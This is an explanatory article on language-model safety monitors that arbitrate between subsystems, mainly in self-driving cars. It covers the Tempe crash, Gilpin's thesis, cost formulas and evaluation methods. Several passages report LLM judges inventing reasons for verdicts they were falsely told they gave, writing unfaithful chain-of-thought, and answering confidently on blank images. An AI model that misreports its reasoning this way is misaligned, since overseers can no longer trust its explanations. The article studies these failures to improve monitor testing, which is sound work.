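# AI safety monitors that explain their verdicts, and the risk of confident wrong decisions

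## What an arbiter monitor does, and what its explanation can and cannot show

A safety monitor watches a larger system while it runs and steps in when something looks wrong. Some monitors also have to decide which part of the system to trust when the parts disagree. A newer kind gives this task to a large language model (LLM), which explains its decision in ordinary language. These explanations may make the system safer, or they may just make its decisions, including the wrong ones, easier to accept.

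In an invented example, a self-driving car is travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road. Its camera software reports a clear lane, but its lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, reports an object in the lane 30 metres ahead. The car needs about 14 metres to stop, which leaves roughly a second to decide. The monitor compares the two outputs and returns the decision "trust the camera", with a one-sentence explanation that the laser reading is probably spray and the image shows an open lane. The decision goes to the planning software, and the car drives on. The explanation has no effect on the brakes, though a safety driver may read it at the time, or an engineer a week later.

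The camera software and the lidar are subsystems, as a planner or a software agent can be. A subsystem is part of a larger system, and the rest of that system may accept, give less weight to or override its output. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) points out that conventional driving systems chain such parts together, from perception through planning to control, so an error in an early part travels forward and grows. An arbiter monitor, or arbiter, is a monitor that chooses between subsystems, or that allows or blocks a proposed action. Its verdict is the decision alone, without any accompanying text, and its explanation is the reasons it gives in natural language. An LLM judge is a language model used to score, compare or approve outputs. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple,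 2026) models such a judge as producing two separate outputs, a ranking and a free-text justification. An arbiter built on a language model likewise produces a verdict and an explanation as separate outputs.

If the object is a fallen ladder and the arbiter trusts the camera, that is a miss, because a real danger gets through. If the object is only spray and the car brakes, that is a false alarm. How many of each occur depends on the base rate, the share of cases in which something is really wrong. Suppose the sensors disagree 1,000 times and there is a real obstacle in 20 of those cases, a base rate of 2 percent. An arbiter that always trusts the camera is right 98 percent of the time but drives into all 20 obstacles. One that catches 18 of the 20 and brakes in 5 percent of the empty-road cases stops the car 67 times, 49 of them unnecessarily. Its accuracy is 95 percent, lower than that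 of the arbiter that never brakes.

Always trusting the lidar doesn't solve the problem either, because it can deliver late scans, dropped scans and false short-range readings. *Robust Global-Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors* (2026) describes how these errors set off premature manoeuvres when a simple distance threshold governs the car. Sometimes no subsystem is at fault. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) start from real cases in which a truck carrying unlit traffic lights confused a Tesla's autopilot, even though the detector had correctly found traffic lights. They built a monitor that turns the camera view into a text description twice a second and asks a language model whether anything in the scene could mislead the car.

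The idea of an arbiter that explains its decisions predates the versions built on LLMs. In *Anomaly detection through explanations*, Gilpin (2020) proposed an "explanation synthesizer" to reconcile subsystems that disagree. Such designs also exist outside driving. In *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture*, Yue Wu (2025) lets a language model overturn the diagnosis of a statistical engine that reads machine vibrations, though this has so far been tested only on simulated data. Software products already include arbiters. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, when the coding agent Codex requests an action outside its sandbox, a separate reviewer agent can decide whether the action runs and return a rationale. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a comparable automatic check.

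### Why fluent reasons can follow any verdict

A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) traces how this works inside the network. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The monitor's verdict is a few tokens produced this way, and its explanation is a few dozen more. No step compares the explanation with whatever inside the network produced the verdict. If the verdict comes first, the model writes the explanation as a continuation of it, so after "trust the camera, because" it will probably give a reason to trust the camera.

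An experiment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) isolates the effect. The experimenters showed a model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly. The model had not made a choice at that point, and its later answers spread across all ten. The experimenters then sampled one option and added it to the conversation history. After that, the model kept to that option in about 99 percent of runs, and its explanations matched it. In a control where the history contained both a secret choice and a reason for it, the model repeated the supplied reason. A reader who sees only the final text cannot tell whether the model recovered an earlier reason or made one up when asked.

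An LLM judge can even improvise an argument for the opposite of its own verdict. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu (2026) had judges choose the better of two responses, then told them they had chosen the other one. In one exchange, DeepSeek-V3 picked response B and called A unhelpful and repetitive. After the switch, it argued that A was stronger because A addressed the request directly. That was one lapse in a pilot of 100 pairs. Of fifteen judges in the main experiment, nine almost always caught the switch, while six accepted it in 4.1 to 33.0 percent of trials. Judges often needed their earlier text in view to catch the switch. When DeepSeek-R1's first answer contained only a label and no reasoning, its acceptance of the switch rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. In Wu's companion study, 50 human annotators missed 91 percent of such switches.

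A model can give an unfaithful explanation even when nobody tries to trick it. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models answered yes to both and defended each answer with a coherent argument. The rate reached 13 percent in one production model but was only 0.04 percent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 with reasoning mode on, so better models do this far less.

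*Information Coordination as a Bridge* (2026) includes a driving scene in which the camera suggests a van and the lidar suggests an SUV. One language-based design answers that a white SUV is ahead, and another answers that it is likely a white van. Someone reading the log would not question either answer. A third design reports the conflict without naming the vehicle and advises slowing down.

A model can even write a plausible explanation without the evidence. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) tested 12 vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and found that they often gave plausible driving answers when the image was degraded or missing. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) found the same behavior in small open models (2 to 8 billion parameters). Given a blank image, they often recommended an action confidently instead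 of noting that the image was blank. Larger models may well do better, but this needs to be tested.

### Three jobs an explanation can do

People want explanations for different purposes, and much of the confusion about monitors that explain their verdicts comes from assuming that an explanation that serves one purpose also serves another.

An explanation can help produce the verdict if the model writes it first, because the model then predicts its answer from text that includes those reasons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. A model that first writes down the third side, 13 cm, is better placed to reach the perimeter of 30 cm. An arbiter that first notes how many successive scans contained the object may likewise reach better verdicts. Testing this requires comparing its accuracy with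 and without the written steps, since reading the steps can't show whether they helped.

An explanation can report how the arbiter reached its verdict, and it is faithful if it names the evidence that in fact produced that verdict. Barez and colleagues set a somewhat stricter standard. They want an explanation to include all the causally important factors and describe correctly how they combined, though they don't expect it to put every internal computation into words. An explanation can be unfaithful even when the answer is right. They cite work that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The network used something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size, alongside a more exact calculation. When asked, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

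An arbiter's verdict can depend on the order or format of the evidence. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) found that models facing contradictory evidence followed the most recent item more consistently than they followed explicit information about which source was reliable. In *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026), models sided with a user against correct sensors when the readings arrived as numbers. If an arbiter sided with a camera because its message came last, a faithful explanation would give that reason, and one about spray and image quality would be false, even though it would sound better.

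An explanation can also persuade a reader. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, using 100 everyday common-sense questions that people hardly need an expert's help to answer. Participants rated how plausible an answer was on a scale from 1 to 5, with or without an argument written by GPT-4o. Although the arguments contained no new evidence about the situation, arguments for a wrong answer raised its rating by 0.45 to 0.47 points, and arguments against the right answer lowered its rating by 1.08 to 1.39. Even arguments for the right answer lowered its rating, by 0.26 to 0.44, perhaps because people grow suspicious when someone argues for the obvious.

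If text can make people more likely to believe wrong answers and less likely to believe right ones, then operators' finding an arbiter's explanations convincing is no evidence that the reasons improved the verdicts or that they describe how the arbiter reached them. Each claim needs its own test that doesn't rely on anyone's impression of the text.

Researchers often skip those tests. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers from mid-2024 to mid-2025 that used written-out reasoning. In 21.7 percent of them, a central method or safety claim depended on that reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 37 papers on autonomous systems.

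### Right and wrong verdicts, sound and unsound explanations

An explanation is sound, as the term is used here, when the evidence it names is real, produced the verdict, and is a reasonable basis for it. A verdict can be right or wrong whether or not its explanation is sound. In each cell below, a grey ladder lies in the lane, and the lidar detects it but the camera software does not.

| | Sound explanation | Unsound explanation |
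|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | The arbiter trusts the lidar because the object held its place over ten scans, and writes that. | The arbiter trusts the lidar and brakes. It writes that the road is wet. The road is dry. |
| Wrong verdict | The lidar has given false short-range readings all morning. The arbiter discounts it for that reason, and writes that. | The arbiter follows the camera because its message came last. It writes that the laser reading looks like spray and the image shows an open lane. |

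A correct verdict with an unsound explanation does no harm in that instance, but it may not be based on the scene at all. In tests by Gangisetty and colleagues, the smallest model leaned heavily towards "yes" when asked about precautions in bad weather and darkness. It scored 80.2 percent at night, when "yes" is usually correct, and 36.6 percent on clear days. The unsound explanations they examined relied on general safety rules and invented details, such as wet roads. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests for the same weakness by asking each question twice, with and without the visual evidence that would justify an answer.

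A sound explanation can still lead its reader to take a step that doesn't work. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) studies explanations of denied requests. For example, a family's application for public housing fails on two independent grounds, and a model correctly names only one. The family fixes that problem, reapplies, and is refused again. Of 17,859 explanations that stated a complete and true reason, 37 percent left the requester in this position. LLM judges that checked whether the reasons were correct passed nearly all the explanations, but a strong judge caught the problem when asked whether following the advice would work. This matters for software agents in particular, because the explanation can also serve as advice. Codex returns the reviewer's rationale to the blocked agent and instructs it to find a safer path.

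When the verdict is wrong and the explanation is sound, the car hits the ladder, but the record points to the cause. It shows that the arbiter discounted the lidar because of false readings that morning, so an engineer can repair the sensor or tighten the rule.

The bottom right cell is the dangerous one, especially when the text is convincing. A safety driver who sees only "trust the camera" next to a laser return at 30 metres has some reason to brake, but the remark about spray removes that reason. The same remark also misleads whoever investigates afterwards. Barez and colleagues describe a car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the accompanying text reads "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who believe the text will look for a detection failure instead of a classification failure, and the car will make the same mistake again.

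An explanation that names a concrete fact does have an advantage over a bare verdict, because it gives the reader something to check. In the car example, anyone who looks out of the window can see that the road is dry. But checking takes time and a reader inclined to do it, and in that example there is only one second.

The person approving an arbiter can order the checks so that an early failure decides the outcome. The first check is whether the arbiter beats a simpler rule, such as braking whenever the two sensors disagree. If it does, the second is whether its verdicts are right when the people scoring them cannot see the explanations. Only if the arbiter passes both does the approver need to check whether the stated reasons produced the verdicts and how the explanations affect their readers. The remaining checks cover the limits on what input the arbiter receives and when it may overrule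 a subsystem, and finally its miss rate, both before release and in use.

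## Work out what the arbiter has to beat

The simplest alternative to an arbiter is a fixed rule. A car can follow the same sensor every time, or slow down whenever two sensors disagree, and neither policy needs a language model or an explanation. An arbiter is worth having only if it does better than the best of these rules. In her 2020 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Leilani Gilpin built an early arbiter that uses explanations to choose which subsystem the car relies on, and compared it with a fixed rule.

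### How Gilpin's monitors reach a verdict

Gilpin models a self-driving car on a human organization that divides its work among committees. Her simplified car has three committees, for vision, lidar and "tactics" (braking, steering and power). Each has a "reasonableness monitor" that checks whether its output makes sense and gives reasons. The explanation synthesizer receives these judgements and settles any conflict between them. The reasons are short symbolic statements, for example that an object is large or moving, and the software turns them into English at the end. The system contains no language model. Gilpin wanted the reasons mainly for the machine's own use, as a common language for parts whose outputs are otherwise in incompatible formats.

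Suppose the vision software describes a mailbox crossing the street. The monitor splits this description into an actor, a verb and an object, then uses ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, to match the verb to one of a few basic physical actions. "Cross" matches the action of moving, and a rule allows only people, animals and vehicles to move by themselves. A mailbox is none of these, so the monitor labels the description unreasonable. If the description adds "in a hurricane", the action becomes pushing, which weather can do, and the monitor accepts it. For driving decisions, Gilpin took the rules from the Massachusetts driver's manual, keeping 90 of the 221 candidates that a script extracted.

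The monitor prints the rules and facts it applied, so its explanations are almost guaranteed to be faithful, which can't be assumed of text from a language model, but they can still be badly wrong. Given "a hamburger crossing the street", the monitor approved the scene and explained that a hamburger is an animal that can move on its own. It had followed ConceptNet's links from hamburger to food and from food to animal. Gilpin comments that the judgement is wrong although the reasoning is sound. The error comes from a false starting fact, which readers can spot only because they know what a hamburger is. A false fact about laser reflections would be much harder to spot.

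Gilpin tested the perception monitor on 100 descriptions she wrote, half reasonable and half unreasonable. It got 18 wrong, rejecting 10 reasonable descriptions and accepting 8 unreasonable ones. She traced 14 of the errors to ConceptNet and 4 to the parser. A second test covered 24 driving situations, which combined four states of a traffic light, three movements of the car, and the presence or absence of a pedestrian. The monitor got all 24 right, as expected for a set small enough for the rules to cover completely.

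She also paid 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to rate how convincing 40 explanations were on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average rating was 3.94. Explanations of "reasonable" verdicts scored slightly higher than explanations of "unreasonable" ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. A designer could raise the average rating by improving the wording without fixing any of the 18 errors. Finding out whether the explanations lead people to better decisions would take a controlled study.

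In the thesis, Gilpin cites Herman's warning that relying on human ratings can lead people to build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. She goes further and calls it "fundamentally unethical" to win people's trust with an explanation that makes a complicated system look simpler than it is, since the explanation may hide the system's faults and users may then act on it. She proposes letting readers ask for more detail, and judging an explanation method by how complete its explanations become as they get harder to read. A single average score for how convincing the explanations are can't measure this tradeoff.

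Researchers are still developing this kind of commonsense checking. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) combines it with evidence from collective behavior to correct the perception software's mistakes in labelling objects.

### The priority hierarchy and the argument tree

When the monitors' judgements conflict, the synthesizer turns to a ranked list of priorities: the passenger's safety, then how safe the passenger feels, then comfort, then efficiency. Gilpin implemented only the first. It depends on a definition of a threat. For an object x at moment s:

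threat(x, s) holds exactly when x is moving at s, x is near the car at s, and x is large.

The passenger counts as safe between two successive moments s and t if the car has the same speed and direction at both and no object is a threat at either.

The software builds the argument tree by working backwards from the goal "the passenger is safe" to every condition the goal depends on. For each detected object, at least one of three statements must be true: the object is not moving, it is not near, or it is not large. If all three are false, the goal fails, and the tree shows which subsystem supplied the facts that defeated it. The synthesizer then adopts that subsystem's conclusion. An engineer can add or remove a fact and see whether the verdict changes, which is an advantage over an explanation in fluent prose.

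However, the definition leaves out stationary hazards. A ladder lying in the lane is not moving, so it does not count as a threat, and the rule classifies the passenger as safe. The car would hit the ladder although the tree would record this reasoning accurately.

### The crash in Tempe

Gilpin's main demonstration is a simulation of the first reported case of a self-driving vehicle killing a pedestrian. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing struck a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The final report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the car's software recorded as the car approached her at about 70 km/h (44 mph).

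| Seconds before impact | Sensor and label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar: vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Lidar: unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Lidar: vehicle | Not moving, then travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Lidar: switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the same two |
| 2.6 | Lidar: bicycle | Not moving, then travelling along the next lane |
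| 1.5 | Lidar: unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Lidar: bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new, so it never tracked the object's steady movement across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The software recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but then held back the brakes for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was worried about false alarms. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h (39 mph). The safety driver had been streaming a video on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as the source of several contributing factors.

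Gilpin recreated the scene in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. CARLA could not show a person walking with a bicycle, so she altered the lidar data to reflect the bicycle's length. She wrote the changing labels by hand and assigned them to the vision system. The vision monitor flagged them as unreasonable, because one object cannot be a vehicle, a bicycle and something unknown at the same time. The lidar monitor reported a large moving object that the car should avoid, and the tactics monitor flagged no problem with driving on. The lidar object met all three conditions for a threat, so the synthesizer accepted the lidar's report and discounted vision, although it kept vision's evidence that something was there. It recommended veering and slowing down, and explained that the car was going too fast to stop suddenly.

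In the real crash, the changing labels came from the lidar. Gilpin had worked from the NTSB's preliminary report, which attributed them only to the self-driving software. A monitor that discounts whichever subsystem keeps changing its labels would therefore have discounted the lidar, which her simulation relies on. It might have kept the lidar's evidence that an object was present, as it did for vision. But the threat rule also needs the object to be moving, and Uber's software kept resetting the woman to "not moving". Gilpin's own lidar interpreter might have recovered the motion from the raw data, but the simulation does not test this because the lidar she gave the synthesizer had no conflicting labels. She also ran the analysis on the log afterwards, so the result is little evidence of whether the verdict would have come in time.

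The synthesizer's reason for not braking hard, that the car was going too fast to stop, is also doubtful. It matches one of the tactics monitor's general rules, that a fast car should not stop suddenly, but it was true only near the end. The NTSB calculated that when the car came out of a bend, 3.9 seconds before impact, an attentive driver still had 1.9 seconds to start braking and could have stopped short of the woman.

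A much simpler system might have prevented the death. The Volvo came from the factory with automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its own software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h (10 mph) in the other three. Uber and Volvo said the two systems weren't run together because their radars used the same frequencies and because the brake module had no way to assign priority if both sent it a braking command. The second problem called for an arbiter, and a fixed rule such as "brake if either system sends a braking command" could have been enough.

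Uber's software already had a fixed rule for choosing between sensors, which ranked some above others for tracking an object and gave more weight to recent observations. After the crash, Uber made three repairs, none of which involved an explanation. It kept the factory braking active, made the software remember an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and removed the one-second delay. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber then ran the updated software on the sensor data from the crash, and it identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact. Uber also reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms, although by then it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 40 km/h (25 mph).

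Uber's records also contain a case like the ladder. Before the Tempe crash, an Uber test vehicle hit a bent post that stuck out from a bicycle lane into its path. The post was stationary, so Gilpin's threat rule would have missed it too.

### The test with inserted errors

One reconstructed crash can't show how often an arbiter is right, so Gilpin also ran a larger test. She used nuScenes, driving data from Boston and Singapore in which people have checked the labels and sizes of the objects. Since the data contained no mistakes to find, she added some by corrupting a random half of the objects in each frame. She replaced some labels, so that a pedestrian became a traffic cone, and changed some sizes by a random amount of up to two standard deviations. She kept the size changes small to make them hard to separate from ordinary variation. With much larger changes, she reports, both kinds of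 error fall to nearly zero.

The results are averages over ten runs on 18,538 labelled objects. In the first condition, which has no synthesizer, the system reports every error that any subsystem's monitor finds. In the second, it always prefers one subsystem, which Gilpin chose arbitrarily. The third uses the safety priority.

| Condition | Correct | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
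| No synthesizer | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| One subsystem always preferred | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| Safety priority | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

The safety priority does best on every measure. But the fixed rule, which takes no reasoning, cuts false negatives by more than half, from 7.3 to 3.2 percent, even with an arbitrary choice of subsystem. A developer would measure which subsystem is more reliable and prefer that one, which might narrow the remaining gap.

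None of the three conditions isolates the effect of the explanation text either. The safety condition uses a different decision rule, which could account for the whole improvement. The software writes the English sentences after the decision, so they cannot have contributed. To find out whether the monitors' symbolic reasons help, someone would have to apply the same threat rule directly to each object's size, distance and motion, and compare the results.

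The experiment is easier to set up with language models. In *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), three models each choose the better of two candidates. One version of the system takes a majority vote and breaks ties at random. Another gives the models' written reasoning to a final arbiter, Claude Opus 4.8, with instructions to weigh the arguments and not simply follow the majority. The vote is the fixed rule that this arbiter has to beat. A third version that gave the arbiter the votes without the reasoning would show how much the arguments contribute.

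That contribution could be negative. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), which tests language models as monitors for misbehavior by other models, found that false alarms rose sharply under some prompts in one category of task. Its explanation is that a monitor told to provide evidence reads too much into suspicious text that is easy to quote. Models with fewer misses tended to have more false alarms (a correlation of −0.54), so a lower miss rate alone doesn't show that one monitor is better than another.

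Gilpin recognized that designs like hers are hard to evaluate. In a workshop abstract, *System-wide Monitoring Architectures with Explanations*, she proposes tasks that a person and a machine do together and can complete only if the explanations are good. Such tasks would test the explanations better than asking whether they are convincing, but they would not show whether the arbiter beats a fixed rule.

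### Put a price on each mistake

An arbiter that chooses between subsystems adds value only when they disagree and its verdict changes what the car does. *Information Coordination as a Bridge* contains an example in which the verdict hardly changes the action. Asked about pedestrians near a crossing, one design answers that the sensors conflict and the evidence is incomplete, while another resolves the conflict and answers firmly that pedestrians are present. Both recommend slowing down and preparing to stop.

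For the cases that do matter, let p be the base rate of real dangers among the disagreements. Let m be the share of those dangers that the arbiter misses, and f the share of harmless cases in which it raises a false alarm. A miss costs C_miss and a false alarm costs C_false. If the arbiter always has to decide and cannot hand the case to a person, its expected cost per disagreement is:

cost = p × m × C_miss + (1 − p) × f × C_false

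The same formula gives the cost of each fixed rule. A car that always drives on misses every danger and never brakes unnecessarily, so m is 1, f is 0, and the cost is p × C_miss. For a car that always brakes, m is 0, f is 1, and the cost is (1 − p) × C_false. The arbiter's cost has to be lower than both.

This example again uses the 1,000 disagreements in which only the lidar reports an object, and the arbiter that catches 18 of the 20 real obstacles. Each false alarm adds a penalty of 1 unit. The last three columns give the total penalty when each miss adds 1, 100 or 1,000 units.

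| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Miss costs 1 | Miss costs 100 | Miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always trust the camera | 20 | 0 | 20 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Always brake | 0 | 980 | 980 | 980 | 980 |
| Arbiter | 2 | 49 | 51 | 249 | 2,049 |

Each rule does the least total harm at one of the three weights given to a missed obstacle. When a miss and a false alarm count equally, trusting the camera is best. Anyone who compares accuracy figures implicitly assumes this equal weighting, as *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) points out for medical tests. When a miss counts as 100 units of harm, the arbiter is best by a wide margin. At 1,000 units, it does twice as much harm as braking every time, even though it catches 90 percent of the obstacles. To be best at that weight with the same number of false alarms, it would have to catch more than 95 percent.

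The two break-even points are at about 2.7 and 465 units, and the arbiter is the cheapest of the three only between them. They can be calculated for any arbiter. Let R be the ratio of what the dangers would cost if the car missed them all to what the harmless cases would cost if it braked for them all, or p × C_miss divided by (1 − p) × C_false. The arbiter beats both fixed rules when:

f / (1 − m) < R < (1 − f) / m

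A lower false-alarm rate mainly extends the bottom of the range, where the alternative to the arbiter is driving on, while a lower miss rate mainly extends the top, where the alternative is braking every time. Safety-critical systems usually operate near the top, where the miss rate matters far more than the average quality of the verdicts.

Nobody knows exactly how many unnecessary stops are as bad as one missed pedestrian, but a team that refuses to choose a number still acts as if it had chosen one. Uber's one-second delay made sense only if false alarms were very harmful compared with the harm that a late brake could do. False alarms can cause harm, since a car that brakes hard for nothing may be hit from behind. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, other vehicles ran into the back of Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times, although the NTSB does not link these collisions to unnecessary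 braking. If always braking seems unacceptable, the developer should raise C_false until the formula no longer gives that result, and then justify the value.

It also helps to compare the rules over a range of prices instead of at a single one. *Elaboration on Two Points Raised* describes a graph called the cost curve, which plots expected cost against a quantity that combines the base rate with the two prices. In its example, which uses data on credit applications, a one-level decision tree and a much more elaborate tree perform equally well at a value of about 0.45. The simple tree has a lower expected cost above that value, and the elaborate tree has a lower expected cost below it. A team that is unsure of its prices can use the curve to see whether the uncertainty affects which rule it should choose.

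"Always trust the lidar" and "always brake" lead to the same action in this example, because only the lidar reports an object. They differ when only the camera reports one, which happens often. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares camera-only and lidar-only detectors on about 400,000 labelled objects. Which sensor detects an object depends more on the object's physical cross-section than on its distance. Objects that only the camera detects are most common 10 to 30 metres away, where the laser returns thin out but the image is still sharp enough. A car that always trusted the lidar would therefore ignore these objects when it had little time to react.

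The same work turns these findings into a map of the area around the car, with a reliability score for each sensor in every cell. A stronger fixed rule uses this map to follow whichever sensor has the better record in each cell. The rule is a lookup table, so it gives the same answer every time and takes almost no time to run. An arbiter built on a language model should have to beat both this rule and the cruder ones on the same recorded disagreements.

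### Rare faults make most alarms false

Half of the objects in Gilpin's test were faulty, but on a real road the share would be tiny. The three percentages in each row of her results add up to 100, which suggests that they are shares of all objects. If so, the 1.7 percent of false negatives all came from the faulty half, so the system missed about 3.4 percent of the faulty objects. By the same reasoning, it raised a false alarm on about 9.6 percent of the sound ones. The table below applies these two rates to 10,000 objects, with different shares of faulty objects.

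| Share of objects that are faulty | Real faults flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,830 | 480 | 91% |
| 8% | 773 | 883 | 47% |
| 2% | 193 | 941 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 959 | 1% |

The monitor is equally good in every row. With one faulty object in 1,000, it still finds nearly all the faults, but about 99 of every 100 alarms are false. People tend to overlook this when they read that a system is 93.5 percent correct, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy.

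Monitors built on language models have the same problem. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests how well they detect faulty citations in scientific papers. If 2 percent of the citations are bad, only 4 percent of the ones GPT-5.1 flags are really bad. Two DeepSeek models catch at least 89 percent of the bad citations, but they flag so many good ones that fewer than 3 percent of their alarms are real. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can predict another model's unethical actions. A monitor counts as informative only if, when 8 percent of cases are bad, it misses no more than 25 percent of the bad cases and at least 70 percent of its alarms are real. A monitor that just met both limits would have a false-alarm rate of under 3 percent. At the rates calculated above, Gilpin's system would easily meet the limit on misses but fail the one on alarms.

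A monitor can be useful even when a large share of its alarms are false. If acting on a real alarm prevents all the harm of a miss, an alarm is worth acting on when the chance that it is real exceeds C_false / (C_miss + C_false). With one faulty object in 1,000, Gilpin's system would therefore be better than no monitor only if a miss does more than about 99 times as much harm as a false alarm. That seems likely if the system brakes gently for a possible pedestrian, but it is much less clear if it makes an emergency stop on a motorway.

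The threshold also depends on how well the rest of the system handles an unnecessary intervention. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) measures this in models that solve problems in written steps, by inserting a marker of uncertainty after a step a monitor has flagged. Llama-3.1-8B handles interruptions to sound reasoning badly, so at least 56.0 percent of the flags have to be right for the intervention to help on balance, or 58.9 percent if the marker also prompts the model to rethink the step. In another case, the monitor could be wrong more than 70 percent of the time and the interventions would still help on balance.

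Running the arbiter only when the subsystems disagree is an easy way to raise the base rate. Suppose again that one object in 1,000 is faulty, and that the sensors disagree about 20 of the 1,000, including the faulty one. The base rate among the disagreements is then 5 percent, and at the same miss and false-alarm rates, about 35 percent of the alarms would be real instead of 1 percent. But the arbiter can't catch a fault on which both sensors agree. Disagreements are probably also harder to judge than ordinary objects, so rates measured on all objects, like those in the thesis, are likely too optimistic. A developer needs to measure p, m and f on recorded disagreements from the system that the arbiter will monitor.

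## Score the verdicts with the explanations removed

The formula for an arbiter's loss uses its miss rate and its false-alarm rate, and both depend only on the verdicts. The people who score the verdicts should not see the explanations, because good writing can make a wrong verdict look right.

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to predict whether the court found a violation and explain why. Three senior law students, who had the court's own reasoning in front of them, then rated how thoroughly each explanation worked through the legal test, with 5 as the top score. Explanations of correct predictions averaged 4.27 and explanations of wrong ones 4.20, so an approver could not have used these ratings to find the wrong predictions.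 The predictions were right in 77 to 82 percent of cases, depending on the prompt, which is barely better than always answering "violation", which is right in 77 percent.

### Build cases with known answers

The test set should consist of disagreements where evidence independent of the arbiter shows which subsystem was right. Recorded disagreements are the best source, since later frames of a drive usually show whether there was a ladder in the lane. Real faults are rare, though, so a team will probably have to create some.

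One method is to insert known errors into a sound case. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, using the six problems of the 2025 US mathematical olympiad. They took a correct proof, picked a target grade between 0 and 7, and inserted errors, such as a lemma used without justification, that would bring the proof down to that grade under a marking scheme. For each of the 48 proofs, they knew what was wrong and how much it mattered. Gilpin's corrupted labels were a cruder version of this method. Inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, so it is safer to report the two kinds separately.

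Each subsystem should also be right in a fair share of the cases, or an arbiter that always follows the same subsystem will score well.

The arbiter should run exactly as it will in use, explanation included, and the tester should delete the explanation before anyone scores the verdict. A separate experiment that forbids the explanation is also worth running, because it shows whether writing the reasons first improves the verdicts enough to justify the extra time.

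Decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, already provide some evidence on this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared the decision model Jev with three LLM judges that write explanations. Jev was significantly more accurate in four of 27 comparisons and significantly less accurate in four, and the LLM judges cost at least 16 times as much. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) found that five LLM judges from 2026 took 2.8 to 5.8 seconds per verdict, mostly to write the explanation. Six of the eight decision models it tested took less than 0.6 seconds, which is within the limit of about one second for the car in the earlier example.

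It is tempting to let another LLM judge supply the correct answers, but then its errors distort the arbiter's score. Let θ be the share of the arbiter's verdicts that are right, a the share of right verdicts that the judge accepts, and b the share of wrong verdicts that it accepts. As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows, the score will on average be:

measured score = θ × a + (1 − θ) × b

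*Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested how well language models check generated feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. The models accepted more than 96 percent of the valid outputs but caught fewer than 25 percent of the invalid ones. A judge this lenient, accepting 96 percent of right verdicts and 75 percent of wrong ones, would score an arbiter that is right 60 percent of the time at 88 percent and one that is right 90 percent of the time at 94 percent, shrinking a 30-point difference to 6. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction that uses the judge's two error rates, but those rates first have to be measured on cases with known answers.

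### Report misses and false alarms separately

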